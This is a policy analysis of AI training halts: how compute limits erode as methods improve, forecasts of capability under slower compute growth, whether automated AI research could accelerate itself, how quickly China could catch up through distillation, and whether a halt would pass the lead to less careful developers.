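Laboratories that obey a compute limit can still weaken its effect by improving their training methods. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as MIRI's limit allows. If methods improve threefold a year, a run at the limit could match it after about 15 months. That would take about seven months if methods improve tenfold a year, and about four months if they improve sixtyfold. Scher and colleagues accept this, and expect that models trained at the limit when an agreement starts could already be much more capable than models of that size today.

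The parties could lower the limit as methods improve. If methods improved tenfold a year, holding capability constant would mean cutting the limit from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP within two years, and MIRI's draft requires no monitoring below 10^22. Such progress would also make the small clusters that the draft exempts more important, because sixteen H100s running without a break need about two years to perform 10^24 operations but only about a week to perform 10^22. *The Closing Window* argues that if progress went far enough for someone to train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, governments could probably no longer control AI through compute.

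This is why both MIRI papers propose restricting research as well as chips. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold back AI progress for more than a few months. Governments could check compliance by tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, but researchers could move to a country that refuses to take part. The restrictions would also have to cover ordinary academic work on efficiency, since a published paper helps a hidden programme as much as a legal one.

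### A forecast of capability when compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much later AI systems would reach certain capabilities if compute grew more slowly. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In the paper's data, time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

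Their theory has three steps:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.
2. Researchers improve the methods by running experiments, and they need ever more experimental compute to keep improving at a steady rate, because ideas get harder to find.
3. Compute and time horizons have both grown at steady rates, so over time the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of research compute.

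If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Taken literally, the theory implies that capability would eventually stop growing if compute did. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the transition from one steady growth rate to another, which takes only months while compute is growing quickly. After a halt, the transition would last much longer and the programme would slow gradually, as in the last column of the waiting table.

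To test the theory, they needed models that differed in compute but not in method, so they used two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. If the theory holds, a given percentage increase in compute should lengthen the time horizon by the same percentage at every size and in both families. Their 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of compute. After they allowed each combination of model family and test its own starting level, a single slope explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same body of data, so some sizes used their compute less efficiently than others, and correcting for that raised the figure to 95 per cent.

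The evidence is weaker than those percentages make it seem. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from other tests. They ran METR's tasks only on the Llama models, and less carefully than METR usually does. The gains also seem to level off among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues call their results consistent with the theory but not decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its computing budget to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI system that completes month-long tasks 50 per cent of the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80 per cent of the time arrives seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years.

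In one check, staff numbers kept growing, and halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. In another, assuming that the gains really do level off had a much larger effect, lengthening the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

These delays come from slower compute growth at a single company, and a halt would be much more severe. They therefore support the claim that leaked programmes would move slowly, as long as compute is what drives progress.

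Some of the paper's inputs are out of date. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's horizon, measured at 80 per cent reliability, at 4.2 months. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. If the horizon doubles about every four months, it would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the first half of 2027, roughly two years earlier than on the paper's trend line. This projection will be hard to check because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

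The faster trend also weakens the link between capability and compute. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected show no matching acceleration in compute, although data on training compute since 2024 is scarce. If capability sped up for other reasons, such as better data or help from AI systems, a compute slowdown would delay progress less than Whitfill and colleagues predict. They assumed that research labour, whether human or AI, does not limit progress. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make that rating.

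### How strongly research depends on compute

Gan's elasticity of 0.5 is a convenient middle value with little evidence behind it. The actual elasticity depends largely on whether researchers can make up for missing chips. If they can, a developer that loses most of its compute but keeps its staff can run fewer, more carefully designed experiments, so the elasticity is low. If every idea needs a large test, extra researchers help little and the elasticity is close to 1.

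Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company changed its mix of staff and chips as wages rose and computing became cheaper. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can easily replace the other and 0 when neither can replace the other at all.

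Two versions of the model produced opposite results on whether research staff can replace chips. When research compute was measured directly, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so staff could readily replace chips. When it was measured by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, the elasticity was about zero, so staff could hardly replace them at all. The results differ because computing became cheaper over the decade, while the cost of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages as frontier models grew.

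Suppose a third of research spending goes on salaries, roughly the share in an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and a developer loses 99 per cent of its chips but none of its staff. It keeps about 20 per cent of its research effort under the first result and 1 per cent under the second. These figures match research elasticities of about 0.35 and 1. If the first result holds, it would mostly benefit a country outside the halt with many researchers and few chips, since a small covert programme would be short of both.

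The data cannot settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, and they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute for every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite work finding that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Whitfill and Wu warn that if the ratio of research to training compute changed much over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the one for frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

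Whitfill and colleagues use another estimate in an appendix, which weights staff at about two-thirds and compute at about one-third in OpenAI's research. The research elasticity would then be at most about 0.33, provided the developer keeps its staff.

Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and suggest ways to improve it. Companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Forecasts of halts are also uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A*, from the team behind AI 2040, reports that team members had different intuitions about covert programmes and that their modelling of them remains very uncertain.

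Values between about 0.3 and 1 are all defensible. With 99 per cent compliance, a year's progress takes four years at 0.3 and a century at 1.

### When AI systems do the research

Automated AI research changes the problem because a developer with chips can create its own researchers. Chips and staff then stop being separate inputs.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate when AI progress would start to accelerate without any extra people or chips. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and how much capability grows when algorithms become more efficient. If the product is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. They estimate the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so progress would accelerate if each point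 on the index raised research productivity by more than 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that the actual rise has been 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, and it has been increasing.

A hidden programme with a fixed stock of chips would be in this situation. Its progress would slow over time if it were below the threshold, as in the last column of the waiting table, and speed up if it were above, even without buying anything.

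The calculation assumes that methods improve threefold a year. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, the first quantity roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. On those numbers, self-sustaining acceleration would already have begun. The inputs are too rough to support that conclusion, but the disputed rate affects whether acceleration is self-sustaining as well as the length of a wait. Epoch AI makes a similar point about earlier studies, but cautions that methods that work only at large scale would hold the acceleration back.

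A shortage of compute could still limit a programme with unlimited AI researchers. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses an argument based on American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, unlimited labour could make software progress at most about six times faster. A programme that evaded the halt and worked at a tenth of the old pace would then reach at most about 60 per cent of that pace.

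Other researchers doubt that compute would be such a firm limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9, where anything above 1 means that full automation would speed up progress, and describes the evidence on compute as mixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if such an explosion is possible, hardware constraints would not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. A newer model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), considers only whether AI labour can replace human labour. It omits experimental compute, so it cannot show how much a chip shortage would slow a leaked programme.

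Whitfill and colleagues state that their forecast applies only until AI labour drives progress, so automated research would also invalidate it. Compute limits would weaken faster too, because every efficiency that automated researchers find lets the next legal training run produce a stronger model. In Gan's calibration, the most advanced models make research ten times as productive, enough to cancel the effect of 99 per cent compliance at an elasticity of 0.5.

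The AI Futures Project expects large speed-ups to come late. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, partly because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. If large speed-ups do come late, the compliance table would remain a reasonable guide for a halt that starts before AI systems can do most AI research. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to take effect before then.

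## How quickly an unrestricted rival catches a halted leader

A country that openly refuses to join a halt can use all its chips, hire freely and learn from whatever the halted side has already released. The obvious case is an American halt that China ignores, and nearly all the evidence concerns those two countries.

Amodei argued in his September essay that if democracies slow down by more than the lead their companies hold, unrestricted Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

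The lead is also the wrong quantity to measure, because a halt's usefulness depends on how long the rival takes to catch up. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people usually quote the lead because catch-up time has to be forecast from assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI's average gap of seven months comes from its capabilities index. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 145 on the index when it came out in November 2025. The first American model to score higher was OpenAI's o3, released in April that year, so Kimi was almost seven months behind.

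Any single comparison like this is imprecise. Epoch AI's range for the Kimi score is about 143 to 147, and the American frontier rose by roughly a point a month during 2025, so the lag could have been two months longer or shorter.

The choice of date matters more. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it. If the announced version was already as good as the released one, Kimi trailed it by more than ten months. ChinaTalk argued in December 2026 that release dates understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. Its author personally adds two months for this, for a lead of about nine months. Those extra months would still count in a halt, because a ban on new training would not take away models that companies had already trained.

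Other measurements from 2026 mostly put the gap at four to eight months. In April, the US government's AI testing centre estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated that they trail closed models by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's time horizons and found that they were doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, the gap would keep shrinking even without a halt.

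Claims that the gap has vanished rest on narrower comparisons. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported on a Stanford index that found American and Chinese models almost level in performance. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the text ranking on Arena, where users vote on competing models' answers. But Anthropic had already released a stronger model, Fable 5, in June.

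By late 2026 the gap was clear again. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its mix of tests, which slightly lowered the Chinese scores but explains only a little of the 18-point gap.

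### What the follower gets from the leader

ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind another and keeps up with much less effort because the rider in front blocks the wind. If the rider in front stops, the one behind has to do all the work.

Distillation is the most discussed channel. Developers now train frontier models with reinforcement learning, in which they give a model a goal, such as solving a hard maths problem, and let it search for solutions by trial and error. American companies use more than half their compute for this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can skip much of the search by training on the finished solutions. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own strongest model, and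 the small model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba accounted for over 151 million of them, 80,000 Hours reports. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a developer who distils, or trains its model on another model's answers, can choose which skills to copy through the questions it asks.

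Followers can also gain by waiting to buy training tasks and specialised datasets. The companies that sell them charge frontier laboratories a premium, and ChinaTalk says they often sell the same material much more cheaply a few months later. The later price can be perhaps a tenth of the original, which leaves followers more to spend elsewhere. Followers also learn from leaders which methods are worth trying. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information. Several laboratories likewise built reasoning models soon after OpenAI showed that they worked.

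These gains mainly help a follower catch up. Epoch AI argues that a lab with little compute can overtake the leader only through its own innovations. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. But *The Imitation Trap*, by AI Under Heaven, cites a Chinese outlet's account that Zhang said copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever put ByteDance ahead.

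During a training halt, American companies could still sell access to their existing models, so Chinese laboratories could go on copying them. Copying would help less as the laboratories caught up, because they would have less left to learn.

### Gan's model of catching up

Gan turns this into an equation. The follower's speed has two parts, its own research and a fixed share of the remaining gap that it closes each month through diffusion:

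*speed = a + d × gap*

Here *a* is the follower's own research and *d* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. When the leader halts, the gap stops being replenished, and the follower closes it in

*catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d*

where *u* is diffusion divided by own research at the moment of the halt.

Gan's main case has a six-month lead and a catch-up time of 12 months. To see how both can be true, call the gap at the halt 100 points and suppose that *a* is constant. The two figures then require the follower to gain 3.4 points a month from its own research and to close 13.3 per cent of the gap through diffusion. At the halt it therefore moves at 16.7 points a month. It would cover 100 points in six months at that speed, which is what a six-month lead means. Then it slows:

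| Months since the halt | Gap remaining (points) | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 3 | 59 | 67% |
| 6 | 31 | 45% |
| 9 | 12 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

After six months, nearly a third of the gap remains, although the lead alone would suggest that the follower had caught up. By month 12, the follower is progressing only through its own research, at a fifth of its old speed.

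Gan's full version also includes growth in compute and AI models speeding up research. In this version, diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and initially supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

The 12-month catch-up time is an input to Gan's model. Gan took it and the lead from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgements, and chose *a* and *d* to reproduce them. Those two numbers imply the 81 per cent diffusion share, which nobody has measured. Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates of any country's capabilities. Small changes in the inputs change the implied share considerably. In the constant-speed version, with catch-up still at 12 months, it is 94 per cent if the lead is four months and 58 per cent if the lead is eight.

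If none of the follower's progress came from diffusion, it would take six months to close a six-month lead after the leader halted. If diffusion supplied half of its progress, catching up would take a little over eight months, and at 95 per cent it would take about 19. The extra time therefore depends on how much of China's progress comes from the United States, so evidence on that share would be the most useful.

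### What the chip gap implies

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimated the lead of the top American laboratories from their sixteenfold compute advantage, which counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute then used evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments to estimate that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that lead.

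80,000 Hours describes distillation as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because a sixteenfold advantage is a fourfold advantage twice over, with each fourfold step worth 6.5 months. Each doubling of compute is therefore worth a little over three months.

The institute's "half" and Gan's 81 per cent measure different things. The institute estimates that distillation recovers half of the lag the chip gap would otherwise cause, while Gan's figure is the share of the follower's progress in a given month that comes from the leader. The institute's estimate still suggests a range for the catch-up time. If China's compute kept growing as before, it could reach a frozen American frontier without copying about 13 months after the halt. Copying has already brought it to within 6.5 months. China would catch up in about 6.5 months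 if it kept that gain and built on it, or in up to 13 if the gain faded as there was less to copy.

One can also put the chip ratio into Gan's model. With a sixteenth of the compute and an elasticity of 0.5, the follower's own research should run at a quarter of the leader's full speed, compared with Gan's fitted figure of 13 per cent. At a quarter speed, with diffusion unchanged, the follower catches up in about nine months instead of 12. If diffusion stops at the moment of the halt, catching up takes about 13 months, the same as the institute's figure. The match is partly luck, since Gan's model describes a future period in which AI speeds up research, but a range of roughly nine to 13 months still seems more defensible than a single figure of 12.

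ChinaTalk suspects that the institute's estimate of 6.5 months is too low, because China also gains from cheaper datasets, theft and shared ideas. It rejects the argument that Chinese laboratories make up the difference by using chips more efficiently. Laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so they should find efficiencies at least as fast, and Chinese discoveries also spread to American laboratories.

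Other researchers think distillation matters less. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes from experience at Zyphra, an AI developer that also distils. He says developers mostly use distilled data to get a model started, and that the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, which a follower has to run itself. Chinese laboratories distil because it is cheaper and less trouble than hiring experts to write examples, and China has plenty of experts. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the impact of the campaigns that Anthropic first disclosed as very mixed, but adds that copying in a well-chosen area can produce large gains.

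If they are right, China's own research is stronger than Gan assumes and a halted leader has less time. The disagreement is partly about how developers make frontier models. Beren argues that reinforcement learning produces the large gains. According to the Hindustan Times, this is also why copying saves so much, since the copied answers come from that expensive training. A follower that still needs its own reinforcement learning afterwards saves only some of the cost.

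### Whether new defences will slow the copying

American companies began to block distillation more seriously in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated detectors to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Both companies are reporting on their own defences, and ChinaTalk notes that even Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them.

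ChinaTalk reports that resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and that some sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. It also reports that researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that other models improved greatly when trained on these reconstructions.

Coding is the hardest area to protect. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer sees every action, even if the reasoning stays hidden. Chinese developers can test the resulting code automatically and train further on what works. Coding also seems to be what they have copied most. According to Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure, the Chinese company MiniMax concentrated on coding and accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million messages. Since AI research is largely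 software work, coding is also where copying would most help a rival speed up its own research.

Stricter defences against distillation cost the companies money. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. A company that could not train stronger models would have only its existing ones to sell. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make the copies more expensive or worse, and that governments might need other tools.

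The effect would also vary between Chinese companies. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent laboratories copy because they lack data, while laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from the parent's other businesses. It added that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies copying. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the biggest copying campaign of all, which suggests that a company with its own data still finds copying worthwhile.

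The latest forecasts show the gap widening. Tom's Hardware reports that it could reach nine months, partly because of the defences and partly because Washington has restricted Chinese rental of chips abroad. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. The rental restrictions alone could account for much of the change. If Chinese developers lost all the chips they rent abroad, about 36 per cent of their compute by ChinaTalk's count, their lag would grow by about two months on the Institute for Progress's scale.

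Some organisations hope for a much longer lead. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation, though both policies would also help Anthropic commercially. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* predicts that fully enforcing controls on chips, models and chipmaking tools would open a lead of years.

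A longer lead does not lengthen the possible halt by the same amount. A six-month lead could allow a halt of nine or 12 months partly because the follower depends on copying the leader and slows when the leader stops. If defences against copying work before the halt begins, the measured lead grows, but the follower is then doing its own research and does not slow much during the halt. On the institute's numbers, perfect defences would raise the lead from 6.5 to 13 months, while the catch-up time would rise from between 6.5 and 13 months to 13.

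In Gan's model, defences that take effect at the start of a halt lengthen the catch-up time moderately. Halving diffusion raises it from 12 months to 14.9, and setting diffusion to zero in Gan's equation gives about 20. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter gives 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity gives 13.3. Chip controls work mainly by slowing the follower's research and the growth of its capacity, so in Gan's baseline, limiting copying adds more time than a comparable success in limiting chips. That advantage would shrink if the follower's own research were stronger than Gan assumes.

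Blocking the copying could eventually make the rival stronger. Many Chinese researchers already doubt that relying on American models is wise, according to Hindustan Times. A laboratory that had to build its own training tasks and data would progress more slowly at first, but it would be better prepared to continue once it reached the frontier.

### When the rival overtakes

In Gan's main case, China catches up after 12 months if it ignores an American halt. A slowdown can last much longer before China catches up. If the leader keeps advancing at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, the follower never passes it, because the follower's gains from diffusion shrink towards zero as the gap closes.

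To stay ahead, the leader in effect has to do only as much research as its rival does unaided, which is easy for a country with far more chips. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. If the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute is 0.5, the leader can match that with 0.86 per cent of its compute, compared with the 50 per cent it would use at full speed. If it uses only 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. If the follower's own research ran at a quarter of the leader's full speed, as the chip ratio suggests, the leader would need to use about 3 per cent.

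This weakens Amodei's claim that the lead limits how far democracies can slow. A complete American halt could last somewhat longer than the lead, and a deep slowdown could last indefinitely without China overtaking the United States, so long as the chip advantage held. ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion by considering limits on the compute that companies use, or on their use of AI to automate research. It expects such limits to use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it, so it thinks the United States could regulate without an agreement with China.

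When the leader slows down, its lead shrinks to a smaller steady size, so a rival could catch up sooner if the leader later stopped completely. A government that let training proceed only very slowly for two years and then needed a complete stop would have much less than 12 months before the rival caught up.

The leader has least time against a rival with similar compute. Gan keeps the lead at six months and varies how the follower got there:

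| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Follower's own research, compared with the leader's full speed | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 months |
| 0% | 100% (equal compute) | 4.4 months |

The last figure is shorter than the lead itself because compute doubles every six months in the model. The leader built its lead with fewer chips than it has now, so a rival with the leader's current number of chips would do the same work faster.

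A follower can also catch up without winning. Gan simulates a follower that races while the leader waits for three years. The follower passes the frozen frontier, but once ahead it has nobody to copy and advances at its own slow pace. When the leader restarts, it takes less than four months to reach the end of the scale, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and it gets there before the follower. The leader wins because its stock of chips keeps doubling during the halt, reaching 64 times its original size. A halt that also froze chip production would give the leader no such advantage. Once overtaken, the leader would also spend the rest of the three years exposed to a rival with better AI, which the rival might use before the leader could recover.

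### Whether the rival would speed up

All these estimates assume that China would carry on much as before. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in a 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten summarised, predicted that governments outside a pause would instead encourage investment in AI to get ahead while they had the chance. She also thought researchers would leave for laboratories in those countries, or work for them remotely.

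The Chinese state could speed up progress without new chips by merging programmes. If four equally equipped laboratories pooled their compute, their research would go twice as fast, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. That would shorten the catch-up time from 12 months to between eight and nine in Gan's baseline, and from nine months to about six in the version based on the chip ratio. This overstates the gain from merging, because it assumes that separate laboratories learn nothing from one another, while Chinese companies publish a good deal.

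AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* found that the United States would keep its lead in compute through 2027 even if China centralised nearly all its chips, the United States hardly centralised at all and chip sanctions remained poorly enforced. That lead would help the United States resume training quickly after a halt, but it would not slow a Chinese programme while American laboratories stood idle.

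More chips would be a bigger change, but China cannot easily get them. Besides the controls on chipmaking equipment, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites the unstable, poorly documented software for Chinese chips. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. State money could pay for less efficient production but could not quickly supply the missing machines.

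A halt could loosen the chip export controls. At present American customers buy any chip that does not go to China, so a ban on sales to China costs Nvidia little. If American companies stopped training and bought fewer chips, Nvidia would have more reason to press for permission to sell there. Amodei's condition for slowing down is that democracies keep their lead as large as possible, and an American halt that led to freer chip sales would work against that condition.

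Qian considers three other advantages often attributed to China, including electricity and data. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Its advantage in data is also weak, since Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content and Chinese laboratories still buy specialised training data. A halt would change little on either point, and the supply of new data for sale might even shrink if American laboratories stopped ordering it.

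A halt could lead AI researchers to leave the United States for China. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much and have too few chips for researchers to test their ideas freely. But these researchers stayed while the United States offered the most compute and the most advanced models to work on. An American halt on frontier training would remove much of that attraction, and researchers of Chinese origin make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States. Qian thinks any brain drain would be too slow to matter during a slowdown, which is plausible for a one-year halt but harder to rely on for a five-year one.

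## Whether the lead passes to less careful developers

A rival that keeps training through a halt is a bigger problem if it is also less careful than the developers who stopped. Critics of halts think it usually would be, and they reason as follows:

1. A rule restrains only the developers who obey it.
2. Careful developers are more likely to obey than careless ones.
3. The developers who keep training during a halt are therefore, on average, less careful than the developers who were training before it.

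If a halt stops four of five careful laboratories and one of five careless ones, the careless share of those still training rises from half to four-fifths. Average care among the remaining developers falls whenever the second step is true, but this does not establish how fast they would move or how much harm they could do.

### Three versions and their replies

Nora Belrose's 2023 essay against a pause is an early and influential version of the argument that a pause would pass the lead to less careful developers. She assumed that any realistic pause would leave out some countries, so capability research would move there, or to illegal laboratories that rented training hardware abroad. Illegal laboratories would presumably care less about safety than legal ones. She also expected that the researchers who left would be the least safety-minded.

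The best reply is that less scrupulous developers who evade a halt are also slowed down by evading it. A laboratory that has to hide, or a researcher who moves somewhere with few chips, gets less done. This reply is strong for small illegal laboratories but weak for a large country that openly refuses to join. Belrose also thought that alignment was going well and that developers could already align GPT-4, then the strongest model, quite well. Many supporters of a halt think nobody can reliably control much more powerful systems. If they are right, it matters far less whether a careful or a careless developer builds such systems first.

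Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was more sympathetic. He wrote in 2023 that the whole world would pause if everyone shared his views, but he worried about a rule with so many loopholes that it worked as an honour system. The people most concerned about risk might then leave AI development while others raced ahead, and protective measures would fall further behind capabilities. Karnofsky disclosed that he had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse, who was Anthropic's president.

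Karnofsky thought an American moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first and no other country joined, because it would show how seriously the United States took the danger. He expected harm from a pause by executive order, which would be patchily enforced and easily reversed by the next president. He held both views with little confidence. The distinction is still useful, because an enforced law, unlike an honour system, also stops the careless companies in that country.

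In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, responds to a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban the construction of data centres. He expects politicians to pass a domestic ban before an election and leave the much harder treaty for later. In his view, compute, capital and talent would then regroup outside democratic control, among people who had learned from the first ban how to avoid another. He thinks a single country that refused a treaty could become the new haven for AI development.

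But a haven would need chips, and few suppliers make them, which is why the Sanders bill includes export controls. Leicht answers that supply chains move over time and that developers can gather existing chips elsewhere. Export controls could plausibly hold back a new haven for a couple of years, but governments could not count on them for decades, and they would not affect chips already exported.

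### What the critics have to establish

The objection holds only if the developers who carry on get ahead, they are less careful than those who stopped, and their lead raises the total risk of catastrophe. Public debate often fails to separate these claims. Scott Bessent told an audience in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. In that remark he claimed only that China would carry on.

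Careless developers may never get ahead. With a research elasticity of 0.5, a hidden programme with 1 per cent of the world's compute would make less than three months of ordinary progress in two years. Even if it took no precautions, it might pose little danger during that time, unless it began close to dangerous capability. A rival that did get ahead could also be just as careful, and then the remaining objection would be about power, not safety.

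### Who is more careful

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of AI companies' safety. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and it called for a pause in 2023.

| Developer | Country | Overall grade (score) | Safety framework | Existential safety | Current harms |
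|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | B− |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C | D | C |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | D− |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | D− (0.88) | D− | F | C− |
| Alibaba | China | D− (0.87) | D− | F | C− |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | US | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

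The top three American companies are clearly ahead of the Chinese ones. But xAI scored below Zhipu and Alibaba, and both Chinese companies did better than Meta on current harms, which covers matters such as safety tests, privacy and the handling of incidents. Averaging the overall scores shows how much depends on who stops:

| Who stops | Who carries on | Average score of those who carry on |
|---|---|---|
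| Nobody | All nine | 1.27 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Meta, Zhipu, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0.75 |
| All five American companies | Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0.64 |
| All American and Chinese companies | Mistral | 0.33 |

The average rating of the remaining developers falls as the halt becomes more complete, as the critics predict. But the average is a poor guide to danger, because the remaining developers also become weaker, and one of them, Mistral, is not within a year of the frontier. The selection problem looks worst when the three best-rated companies stop voluntarily, because Meta and SpaceXAI, each with more than half a million H100-equivalents, would then be among the best-equipped developers still training. An American law would stop Meta and SpaceXAI too.

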